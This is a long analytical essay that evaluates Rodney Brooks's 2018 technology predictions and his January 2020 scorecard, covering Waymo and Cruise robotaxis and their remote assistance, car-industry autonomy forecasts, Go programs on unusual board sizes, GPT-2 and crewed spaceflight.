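# Rodney Brooks's Predictions Scorecard of January 2020 and how its predictions turned out

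## January 2018: the predictions and the rules for scoring them

Each New Year's Day, the roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes his Predictions Scorecard, a blog post grading the forecasts he made on 1 January 2018. The list has 43 entries on three subjects: self-driving cars (along with electric and flying ones), robotics and artificial intelligence, and human spaceflight. Brooks promised to keep reviewing them until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. His second review, dated 1 January 2020, compared the forecasts with the events of 2019.

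According to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and ran the university's AI Lab, then its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, until 2007. He also co-founded Rethink Robotics, which sold robots to factories, and iRobot, which had delivered more than 20 million household robots by the start of 2018. His current company is Robust.AI.

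Brooks (2020) wrote that he made the list to "inject some reality into what I saw as irrational exuberance". He described a public that feared truck driving would soon disappear as a job and hoped that safe roads and a haven on Mars would come just as quickly. In the original post, he complained that pundits made wild predictions and faced no consequences for being wrong. He gave his own predictions explicit dates so that readers could hold him to them.

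### How he chose the dates

Brooks first asks how much of a technology already exists. If nobody has shown it working even in a laboratory, he thinks it is a very long way off, no matter how sound the physics is. If there is only a prototype, he thinks it is still a long way off. He expects a technology before too long only if people already use some version of it at scale and most of the remaining work is improvement. He then adds time for adoption, because people may not want the technology or may be slow to replace what they have.

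Brooks treats electric cars and reusable rockets as "easy" cases, though he grants that both took courage and invention. Carmakers have mass-produced cars for over a century, and an electric car keeps the brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. Reusable rockets also build on older technology, though they look more radical. The main components of liquid-fuelled rockets go back to the German V-2 of the Second World War. Engineers were landing machines on jet thrust in the 1950s, and in the same decade a Russian theorist worked out the grid fins that now steer SpaceX's returning boosters.

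Hyperloop, a proposal to send passengers in capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles per hour, could not draw on a similar stock of existing parts. Somebody would have to invent the life support, a way for capsules to pass stations where they don't stop, and a procedure for rescuing passengers from a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit. They would then have to secure the route and the insurance. Brooks ruled out a commercial passenger service before 2050. When a reader told him that the prototype builders had replaced the original air cushion with magnetic levitation, he took the switch as a sign that the technology did not yet exist.

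Brooks's dates depend heavily on how long he expected adoption to take. For a robot that can navigate almost any American home, the earliest dates he allowed were 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. For a conversational agent that keeps track of a long exchange, he left only two years between demonstration (2023) and deployment (2025), because Google and Amazon had already put the necessary speakers in people's houses.

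Brooks says his method errs toward dates that are too early. He tried it on IPv6, the internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996 because the old one, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. There was no technical obstacle and the need was clear, so his rules of thumb would have put universal adoption at about 2010. In 2014, 99% of traffic still ran on IPv4, and at the end of 2017 the share on IPv6 was between 2% and 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. This is only one example, though, and Brooks chose it himself. When a reader offered the mobile phone as a counterexample, he answered that phones could spread alongside the old network, whereas driverless cars would have to take road space from somebody. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on which precedent one thinks of first.

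He also thinks a forecast should allow for bad luck. In 2011 SpaceX announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would first fly in 2013, but it had still not flown when he made his predictions in January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) did not accept Covid as an excuse for other forecasters' misses. He argued that something unexpected always turns up, and that his own dates were meant to allow for it.

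The 2018 dates are an experienced engineer's judgement, and Brooks does not claim they are more than that. His post has no formula for them and no figure for how long each stage should take. He gave rough figures only in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software takes twenty or more years to reach mass use and hardware longer still, and that reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of large-scale deployment.

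### Labels and colours

Each entry carries one or more of three labels:

- **NET**, "no earlier than": the event will not happen before the stated year. Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales NET 2027.
- **BY**: the event will have happened by the end of the stated year. A private company launches people on a suborbital flight BY 2018.
- **NIML**, "not in my lifetime": the event will not happen before 2050. Hyperloop runs a regular service between two cities: NIML.

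Some entries combine two labels to give a range of dates. For example, Brooks used NET 2023 and BY 2027 for his prediction that AI researchers would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the dominant method since about 2012).

The colours came a year later, with the first scorecard. Brooks (2019) colours a date once he thinks the outcome is settled.

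| Colour | Meaning | Example | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Accurate | The suborbital flight, BY 2018, which took place in December 2018 | January 2019 |
| Red | Too pessimistic: the event came sooner than he said | An event labelled NET 2020 that happens in 2019 | January 2021 |
| Deep blue | Too optimistic: a BY date passed without the event | An event labelled BY 2018 that has not happened by the end of that year | January 2023 |
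| Light blue | Too optimistic: a NET date was technically right, but the event still has not come | A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars, NET 2021 | January 2022 |

In January 2019 Brooks counted five greens and no errors, and his comments that day settle exactly five entries. In two of them he had predicted that academics would grumble about the limits of deep learning BY 2017 and that the technical press would start reporting on those limits BY 2018. The first hardly counts as a forecast, since its deadline had passed the day before he published it and he noted beside it that the grumbling had begun. The second was easy to satisfy. Brooks supported it with links to articles he chose himself, and he admitted that over 99% of stories in the popular press leaned in favor of deep learning.

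The three spaceflight entries carried more risk. Virgin Galactic flew its crew on 13 December 2018, less than three weeks before Brooks's deadline. He had also given NET 2019 for the next launch of people into orbit on an American rocket, which was then officially scheduled for 2018, and 2018 ended without one. The last entry was a trip around the Moon for two paying passengers on a Falcon Heavy, NET 2020. SpaceX moved that trip to a different rocket and to 2023, so Brooks called the result a year ahead of the date. He still calls results early. In July 2026, he settled seven dates from 2026 to 2028 at once in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

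### Which entries can fail, and how

A NET forecast is right if the event happens in the stated year or later, or never happens. A BY forecast is right only if the event happens by the stated year. NIML is equivalent to NET 2050. An event that never happens therefore makes every NET forecast about it right and every BY forecast wrong, so the number of entries of each kind matters a good deal.

| Subject | Entries | With a BY date | NET only | NIML |
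|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 18 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| AI and robotics | 14 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Spaceflight | 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 9 | 28 | 6 |

If all technical progress had stopped on the day of the post, 34 of the 43 entries would have come out right. One of the 34 is ambiguous because the "2025" for deployed conversational agents has no label. The car table is the most lopsided. Its only BY date is 2031, for the forecast that a major city will close a sizeable district to parking and human drivers. Until then, delays cannot make any of Brooks's car entries wrong under the NET and BY rules.

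In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user rexreed pointed out that a forecast of widespread flying cars "no earlier than" (NET) 2025 would still be true if they arrived in 2060. Another user, gwern, suggested replacing the yearly post with a little rock with the words "nothing in AI ever works" written on it.

A NET date is informative when other people expect the event sooner, as many did in 2018, and the joke about the rock overlooks this. Each of Brooks's NET dates could have embarrassed him if those people had been right. SpaceX was promising cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks gave NET 2026. Uber had been talking of autonomous flying taxis by about 2020, and he gave NET 2036 for the first flying car on general sale. Car executives had promised full autonomy within a few years, and he collected their forecasts and checked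 them each January. Denzel, another user in the 2025 thread, defended the NET dates as answers to confident people with earlier dates.

The defence does not cover every entry. Some readers did think a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog (NET 2048) could be built within five years, but hardly anybody turned out to be working on a dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars or a garage where cars park themselves. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for predicting the absence of things no one was working on. He coloured the freeway lane prediction light blue.

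Light blue is therefore his own remedy for the asymmetry, and it is a fair one. But he said only that he "may" use it, and he has used it unevenly. In the same 2022 post he counted his forecast for the first driverless taxi service as correct while remarking that it would probably prove wildly optimistic. Counting only the greens overstates his accuracy. A more informative test of each green NET is whether anyone serious had promised the event earlier, and whether it has happened since.

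### The objection to self-grading

Brooks scores the predictions he wrote. In the 2025 thread, the user qznc thought that anyone who wanted a credible scorecard should put it on an outside platform such as Metaculus, a forecasting site where the terms for settling a question are set in advance and forecasters don't judge their own predictions. A year later, in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, also on Hacker News, bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" over the home robot prediction. Brooks had refused to count small four-legged machines partly because they were unsafe around children, a condition that is not in the 2018 wording.

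Brooks defined some terms carefully, but the wording of other predictions leaves room for interpretation. A flying car must be able to go anywhere a car can go. It must also carry someone in office clothes and without a pilot's licence a hundred miles, much of it in the air, with no flight plan. Other entries have no test. When a reader asked in 2018 how anyone would recognise a "dexterous" robot hand, Brooks called the reader pedantic and replied, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" He also forecast that venture capitalists would tire of deep learning as a selling point, but noted that there would be no way to know exactly when it happened. In his introduction to the car table, he said that the milestones concern viable, sustainable businesses, but he did not repeat this demanding condition in the entry for the first driverless taxi service.

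Brooks also gave no probabilities, unlike other forecasters who grade themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, one of a yearly series going back to 2014, tests calibration by checking whether the events the blogger called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, leaving out entries too confused to judge. Nobody can check Brooks's predictions this way, because he didn't indicate which dates he was sure of and which he only half believed.

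Brooks keeps a record that outsiders can inspect. He has left the original post unchanged, including its typing errors. Each January he copied its tables into a new post and added dated comments, so readers could follow the reasoning behind a grade from year to year. He dropped the long tables in July 2026 but is keeping the annual review. This is more than most forecasters do. In *Worth Reading* (2021), a post on a networking blog, the writer knew of no one else willing to compare their own old predictions with what happened. That overlooks Astral Codex Ten but is close to true of technology pundits.

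The copies are less dependable than the original. The first driverless taxi service is dated NET 2022 in the original 2018 post and in every copy up to January 2021, but NET 2021 in the copies from January 2022 on, although Brooks (2026) states in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he has never changed the text of the predictions or their dates. The change looks like a slip, and it does not affect the grade, since in his view no such service existed at the end of 2021 either.

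Most of the later disputes, though, are about the meaning of the predictions' words, which can shift even when the text is fixed. In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for cases where something appears to have happened years ahead of his date but falls short of what its promoters had promised. He needed it chiefly for taxis that have no driver on board but still call on people elsewhere for help. Readers cannot tell from the 2018 table whether such taxis count as "driverless".

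## January 2020: what the scorecard said about 2019

Brooks called his second scorecard "a boring update" and wrote that little of what happened in 2019 would matter in the long run. He added six comments to his tables (one on cars, three on AI, two on spaceflight) and coloured no new dates. Two of the comments only referred to the previous year's post. He did not address quantum computing or blockchain because he did not feel qualified to judge them.

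Brooks could have marked a sixth date green. He had predicted that a few handfuls of paying customers would take suborbital flights no earlier than 2020, and none had flown by the end of 2019, but he left the date uncoloured.

Brooks had so far found no prediction too pessimistic, and he was starting to worry that he had been too optimistic and "had bought into the hype too much". He thought only one prediction might be too pessimistic, but he declined to name it in case he turned out to be right after all. It may have been his forecast that venture capitalists would not see past deep learning before 2021, which received his first red mark a year later. Withholding the name conflicts with the project's aim of holding him accountable, since nobody can check a doubt he didn't disclose.

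### Waymo in Chandler

In the summer of 2019 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying passengers around Chandler, Arizona, in minivans with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks had predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would start no earlier than 2022. If Waymo's service qualified, he had been too pessimistic by more than two years.

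Brooks called Waymo's taxi service in Chandler a big step forward but did not count it as fulfilling his prediction. Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix with about a quarter of a million residents, the 84th largest city in the country, and he doubted that most Americans would call it a major one. Waymo carried only people it had approved in advance, and it forbade them to talk about rides that went wrong. Staff monitored every trip remotely. The cars also did not run in the rain, when demand for taxis peaks in most cities.

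Reporting from the time supports most of this. In *Waymo's driverless car*, Hawkins (2019) described a ride he took for the technology site The Verge. Only members of Waymo's "early rider" programme could use the driverless cars, and they had to sign nondisclosure agreements. The cars covered about 50 square miles, half of Waymo's full service area, and did not run in rain or dust storms. Waymo's depot was outside the permitted zone, so an employee had to accompany each car into the zone before it could pick anyone up.

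Brooks gave 1,500 monthly users and about 100,000 rides as figures for Waymo's driverless service, but they cover everything Waymo was running around Phoenix. According to Insurance Journal's *How Test of Waymo’s Robotaxi Service in Arizona Is Going* (2019), the driverless option was open to a test group of a few hundred. Phoenix New Times reported that Waymo One, the company's public service, had run almost entirely with backup drivers in its first year. Waymo would not tell Hawkins how many driverless trips it had made. Brooks therefore made the driverless service look bigger than it was, which weakened his own case.

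He also mentioned a new phone app that would open the service to more people. The app let iPhone users join a waiting list, and Waymo (2019) said new riders would still enter the early rider programme first.

His objection to the remote staff is harder to settle. He wrote that every ride had a "remote human safety driver". Nathaniel Fairfield, who led Waymo's work on the software that makes driving decisions, told Hawkins that these employees "don't joystick the car". They watched video from its eight cameras and helped when the software needed information. For example, if people were unloading a van with its doors open, the software could not determine whether the van was about to move off, but a remote employee could supply the answer. By Fairfield's account, the remote staff could not brake or steer the car as a safety driver can.

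In January 2019 Brooks had written that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". If Fairfield's description was accurate, Waymo's driverless cars met that definition. A year later Brooks applied a stricter standard, which disqualified the service if a person was watching from elsewhere. His reason was commercial, because a driverless taxi is meant to save the driver's wage, and a company that needs many watchers saves less of it. Outsiders had only Waymo's account of what the staff did.

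The complaint about rain is mistaken because Brooks predicted a service with "restrictions on weather and time of day", which allows for taxis that don't run in the rain.

He was still right not to count Chandler. The prediction was for a major city, and a few hundred people under nondisclosure agreements are closer to testers than to the public, even if they were paying ordinary fares by December. AMPO's *Robocars 2019 year in review* also concluded that the year had brought no commercial service, but added that the unmanned driving was now "for real". The objection about access no longer applied after October 2020, when Waymo opened the driverless cars to the general public (Waymo 2020).

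### Forecasts by the car industry

Waymo also fell behind its own schedule. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, announced in November 2017 that "fully self-driving cars are here" and promised rides to more people within months. By the middle of 2018, the company had put safety drivers back in the cars, according to a report that Hawkins cites.

Brooks kept a slide of similar promises, copied in March 2017 from a website that collected them. Each line gives a company's forecast for driverless cars, the year it was made and the year it was due. By January 2020 several dates had passed, executives had pushed others back, and none of the forecasts had come true.

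His latest example was Daimler, the parent of Mercedes-Benz. In 2014 its chairman had said that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 its chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check". He said that making the cars safe had proved harder than the company expected, and that it was no longer sure how much money they would earn.

Brooks counted 12 of 21 forecasts on the slide as expired and unfulfilled in 2021, and 17 of 23 in 2022. Three forecasts were due in 2021, so the 2022 count should have been 15 of 21. Brooks did not explain the two extra entries, but he had mentioned in 2020 that the website listed a couple of forecasts he could not fit on the slide. No more forecasts came due in 2022 or 2023, and Brooks (2024) was still "batting 17 out of 17", with six forecasts left.

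Brooks took the forecasts from someone else's website, so he could not have picked only the silliest ones. He decided for himself whether each had come true, but many were so far off that this hardly matters. One forecast had Audi reaching full autonomy by 2017, and another had Ford doing so in 2021. Brooks (2023) pointed out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo, their joint self-driving company, in 2022.

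The boldest forecast came after the slide, in April 2019, when Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 and that they would cost riders much less than Uber or Lyft. Brooks wrote that he had "no real opinion on the veracity" of this, but he also called it bullshit. He and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020.

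Brooks counted zero Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020. By then Musk had made two more forecasts. In July 2020 he predicted level 5 autonomy (a car that can drive itself anywhere) within the year, and in December he predicted full autonomy in 2021. Brooks's count was still zero in January 2022 and January 2023. This is the clearest result in the 2020 scorecard because Musk had given a number and a year, so the outcome didn't depend on the meaning of "driverless".

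### The brain and its 20 watts

Brooks wrote that he had predicted no big AI milestones for 2019 and that "indeed there were none achieved". Researchers were boasting about how fast their computing power was growing, but he thought they had little to show for it. He asked readers to consider how much somebody turning 20 on 1 January 2020 had learned since 2012, with a brain that runs on 20 watts. He argued that machine learning used many orders of magnitude more energy and achieved far less.

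Eight years at 20 watts comes to about 1,400 kilowatt-hours. The energy used to train a machine varies widely, even among programs for the board game Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimated that Facebook's ELF OpenGo took about 74 years of graphics-processor time to train. Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed it after 1.4 years of processor time. Each processor draws up to 300 watts, so ELF OpenGo would have used up to 195,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly 140 times the young person's total. KataGo would have used up to about 3,700, less than three times that total.

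These estimates are rough and leave out cooling and failed experiments, and KataGo learned only Go. Brooks has good reason to say that the 20-year-old can do much more, but his "many orders of magnitude" does not hold for every system. His comparison also ignores what the brain starts with. A year later, Brooks himself wrote that children learn to handle objects in "evolutionarily pre-guided ways".

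### Go on the wrong board

He also argued that trained systems fail when their circumstances change slightly. One of his examples was a Go program trained on the standard 19 by 19 board and then asked, without retraining, to play a human on a 25 by 25 board, "or even an 18 by 18 ...". Another was the video game Quake III Arena with its pixels recoloured or its screen resolution changed. He argued that people would adapt seamlessly, while the machines "will have to start from zero again".

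The 18 by 18 example was already out of date, because KataGo could play a human on that board without retraining. Wu had trained a single KataGo network on every board size from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. For most of the run, at least half of the practice games were on the full 19 by 19 board. The rest were weighted towards the larger of the remaining sizes, so about one game in ten was on 18 by 18.

This doesn't refute Brooks's argument. As Wu notes, almost all the major copies of AlphaZero (DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing itself) could play on only one board size, so the example was fair for most strong programs of the day. KataGo had also trained on 18 by 18 boards, so its success there is little evidence of how well a network plays on a size it hasn't trained on. The 25 by 25 board is the better test of that.

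Go players had begun trying larger boards before Brooks wrote. In February 2019 somebody converted the network of another program, Leela Zero, from 19 by 19 to sizes up to 25 by 25. *Someone made LZ weights files for board sizes 9-25* includes a report from the user bernds, a decent amateur, who rebuilt the software for a 21 by 21 board and found it strong enough to "totally clobber me". In *A new run of KataGo released*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, expected very poor play on much larger boards. But by April 2020 he had released a version that handled sizes up to 29 by 29, using networks trained only on boards up to 19 by 19. The release notes call most of these networks "very, very strong still" and warn that they may misjudge the score or the fate of very large groups of stones.

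In the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, the developer explained why this works. The network processes the board much like a picture. Most of its layers apply one rule to every point, adjusting that point's values according to its neighbours, and the same rule can run on a board of any size. Good moves aren't guaranteed on larger boards, but the network still plays well up to a certain size. He wrote that at sizes of 40 and above, the networks produce "really crazy things".

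So Brooks was wrong about both of the boards he named, although the evidence for 25 by 25 comes from developers and hobbyists, not from matches against professionals. He was right that there is a limit. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" once the board is more than about 30 lines wide, and a volunteer had to train one for months to fix this. A strong human player might play badly on such a board but would still make sensible moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a different weakness on the ordinary board, where opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it.

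Brooks cited no experiment for the Quake example, but it is plausible for a program that learned from raw pixels, since new colours would give it inputs unlike any in its training. "Start from zero" is too strong as a general rule, because the converted Leela Zero network kept most of its skill. In January 2021, after the 29 by 29 release, Brooks said that he stood by all of his comments on learning from games.

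### The press and the next AI winter

One of Brooks's AI forecasts was that BY 2020 the popular press would start running stories saying the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought reporters were "still not quite at the tipping point", though he considered Axios and WIRED close. He cited essays by practitioners as evidence. Some argued that deep learning lacked common sense. Others doubted that success at games would carry over to practical problems, because a game can supply unlimited practice data and most real problems come with very little.

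Brooks acknowledged that essays by specialists are not the popular press, but he expected reporters to follow them. A year later he declared "we are there", mainly because of an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That is a generous reading, since an article about a technology's limits falls well short of announcing the end of its era. In the same comment, he conceded that hype was still the main theme of AI coverage.

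Brooks also feared an AI winter, in which researchers would lose grants and contracts. Earlier bubbles had "decimated" AI research when they burst, and attendance at machine learning conferences had grown about twentyfold. He worried that a collapse in self-driving cars might hurt AI research too. The AI winter did not come, but he was still warning of one four years later, when the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his advice to "get your thick coats now".

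### GPT-2

The scorecard does not mention GPT-2, which now looks like the most important AI release of 2019. OpenAI announced the language model in February but held back the full version until November, citing the risk of misuse. It was a transformer, a neural network design from 2017, with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the web, yet it could also attempt to translate, summarize and answer questions.

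GPT-2 did most of these things badly. In OpenAI's own tests, its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Brooks was judging results by their "impact" on the real world, and GPT-2 had very little in 2019, so an observer could reasonably have passed over it.

In hindsight, GPT-2 was a milestone. GPT-3, released in 2020, used nearly the same design at more than a hundred times the size, and the models behind ChatGPT grew out of that line of work. Brooks later called "ChatGPT and friends" the "indisputable next big thing". He had written in 2018 that the next big thing would be something researchers were already working on and had published papers about, which describes the transformer well. The omission did not affect his scorecard, because no prediction depended on it. But it does weaken his verdict on the year, because he dismissed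 the growth in computing power as expensive and unimpressive, and that growth is a large part of what turned GPT-2 into something useful.

### Robots

The earliest date on any of Brooks's robot predictions was 2025, so he had none to grade yet, and he didn't annotate any of them. Robotics came up only in the comments, where a reader asked whether robots weren't already carrying packages from delivery vehicles into houses.

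"Not in the slightest," Brooks replied. He said that companies had edited their films together from several shots of robots under remote control, and that nobody had shown a robot doing the job by itself, even in a laboratory. He told another reader that the editor of WIRED had once questioned Marc Raibert of the robot maker Boston Dynamics on stage about a video of a robot doing parkour. Raibert admitted that it was the 23rd take and that every earlier one had included a failure.

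Brooks added that real deployment typically comes 30 or more years after the first demonstration. Driverless cars, he said, had been demonstrated on freeways for 32 years, and still nobody had deployed them. This doesn't fit well with his own table, which predicts a laboratory demonstration of package delivery no earlier than 2025 and deployed systems no earlier than 2028. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the table gives only the earliest dates, but if he believed deployment would take 30 years, 2028 was far too early to be a useful forecast.

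### Spaceflight

Brooks reported that no space prediction had been hit or missed in 2019. On 22 February Virgin Galactic flew its current vehicle to space for the second time, with three people on board. As far as he could tell, this was the only suborbital flight with people that year. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, launched its New Shepard rocket three times with nobody inside.

Brooks had predicted that people would next fly to orbit on an American rocket NET 2019, a date he had already marked green, and that one company would do it BY 2021 and a second BY 2022. SpaceX and Boeing had both said they would do it in 2019, but each had a major failure with no one aboard.

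SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule exploded on 20 April during a ground test. The company traced the accident to a valve that failed as the abort engines started. These engines carry the capsule away if the rocket fails during launch, so SpaceX had to show that they worked in flight before the capsule could carry astronauts. It scheduled that test for early 2020.

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on 20 December for what should have been the last test without a crew. Software errors put it in the wrong orbit, and it no longer had enough fuel to reach the International Space Station. Brooks counted its soft landing in New Mexico two days later as a major success within a failed mission.

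Both BY dates were still open, so another year or two of delays from valve explosions and software faults would have proved Brooks wrong. He wrote that he was sure both companies would succeed "eventually".

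## 2020 to 2026: driverless taxis, electric cars and crewed spaceflight

Brooks's 2018 list has five predictions about driverless taxis. The first service in a major US city would come no earlier than (NET) 2022. It would run between marked stops and might shut down at certain hours or in bad weather. Services covering larger areas, in cars that people would drive at other times, would reach ten major cities NET 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest NET 2028. A taxi that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in at least part of a major city would come NET 2032. Driverless taxis would operate on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, NET 2035.

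Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel. Brooks still does not consider the cars truly driverless, because remote staff help them.

### From Chandler to San Francisco

In January 2021, Brooks still refused to count Waymo's Chandler service, which had opened to the public in October 2020. The cars had remote overseers, and Waymo would not confirm that each overseer watched more than one car. Brooks listed nine questions for reporters to ask about any "driverless" test, including whether anyone could stop the car remotely and whether a second car was following it.

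In January 2022 Brooks called his prediction about the first driverless taxi service correct, since nothing had happened "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler". That was fair, because Waymo's only public service before 2022 was in the Phoenix suburbs.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, came closer. Brooks rode in three of its cars in one evening in San Francisco in May 2022, and he called the service "truly driverless" in his next scorecard. By the end of 2023 he had taken dozens of Cruise rides.

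In October 2023 a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged the person twenty feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations that month, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

During the scandal, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car and that these workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. He said the software often resolved a problem before anyone looked at it, and that he believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

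In January 2024 Brooks wrote of Cruise's service, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS." He admitted he was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him, and said he would assume the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise. He had less excuse for his surprise than he suggested, because three years earlier he had himself pointed out that a remote employee monitored each of Cruise's test cars.

### "Hemming and hawing"

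In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco, eight years early, that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He didn't count it because people were still helping the cars, and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. After two dozen rides in 2025, he still complained that Waymo rarely dropped him off right at his house.

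The complaint about stops is weak. Brooks's 2018 table contrasts marked stops, like bus stops, with pick-up and drop-off at arbitrary places. A car that sometimes leaves its passenger half a block from home is much closer to arbitrary drop-off.

Remote help is the serious objection, and the main reason for Brooks's "hemming and hawing" category. He wrote that the companies "never disclose" the people involved, which is unfair to Waymo, whose staff had described the remote help to The Verge in 2019. In July 2026 he wrote that he wanted "to claim accuracy" in cases involving remote help.

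The table shows how much depends on this objection.

| Prediction | Date | If remote help disqualifies a service | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service in a major city | NET 2022 | Right | Right: Cruise started in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Ten major cities, in cars that people also drive | NET 2025 | Right | Right: Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the shared use |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Safe | Very likely right |
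| Any pick-up and drop-off point in a major city | NET 2032 | Still open | Wrong by about eight years |
| Every street in two old neighbourhoods | NET 2035 | Still open | Still open |

So far, the argument about remote help changes the result of only one prediction. The NET 2025 date for ten cities looks well judged if one ignores the part about shared cars, which Brooks now thinks is unlikely before 2050.

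### Has the standard moved?

In the Hacker News thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, the user sashank_1509 accused Brooks of setting a standard so ambiguous that Waymo could probably never meet it. Brooks had written that people intervened every mile or two. The user had heard that the figure was closer to every 100 miles, and suspected that Brooks would explain away even one intervention every 1,000 miles.

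Brooks replies that he has kept his definition of "self-driving" while the term's general meaning has changed. He cites his January 2019 comment, which ruled out remote drivers as well as drivers on board. He also says that everyone in 2018 took the term to imply level 4 automation, in which the car never needs a person to take over as long as it stays within its permitted area and weather conditions.

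The January 2019 comment is good evidence that he didn't invent the rule to exclude Waymo, since no company was then running a taxi service without safety drivers. But by his own account, Waymo's remote staff don't control the steering, brakes or accelerator. They give advice, such as telling a car to go around a parked truck. His standard has therefore changed from ruling out remote driving to ruling out any remote help.

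Marcus makes the same distinction as Brooks. After the Cruise revelations, he called such systems "semi-autonomy" in *Rethinking "driverless cars"* and compared them to driver assistance with the assistant moved outside the car. The comparison fits when a person constantly watches one car. It fits Waymo only if the company has many remote staff or its cars often ask for help, and figures for both are now public.

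### What Waymo's remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. According to his office, he asked how often people intervened, where they worked and what qualifications they had. Waymo (2026) then disclosed that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

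Waymo told Congress that its remote assistance agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as reported in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The exception is a US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped car. About half the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

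California's regulator publishes figures on how often Waymo's cars need help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving. Even so, the rate is about a hundredth of the one Brooks gave in January 2025, and much closer to what the forum user had heard.

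Brooks's best argument is still the commercial one. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he named the rate of human intervention as the measure that would decide whether the business was profitable. By Waymo's figures, its remote agents cost only a small part of what it saves on drivers' wages. But Waymo also pays customer agents to take calls from passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door left open. Assistance stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, and nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that summer carried no passenger.

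The best evidence on Brooks's side is how Waymo's driverless taxis performed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation first, which a human driver would not need. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff could not keep up. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo is changing its software so that cars can act more decisively in a power cut.

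The blackout shows that the cars are not independent, but Brooks's NET 2032 prediction was still too pessimistic. The entry describes what a passenger can do, and San Franciscans have been able to do it since 2024 in cars that nobody is driving, so a red mark would be fairer than an equivocal one.

### Fifty cities

In July 2026 Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He said he would relax his definition to count services with remote assistance, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Waymo had been in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks didn't believe it could go from ten cities to 50 in 2027.

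Relaxing the rule was a fair way to test this prediction because it gave Brooks more ways to be wrong. But if he accepts remote assistance here, he can't reasonably still cite it as a reason not to mark the NET 2032 prediction red.

Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 in Houston and a few dozen in Denver (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, which agrees with *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The recall followed several cases of Waymo cars driving past closed ramps into roadworks.

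Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week nationwide in February. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, even though it had kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July because of safety incidents.

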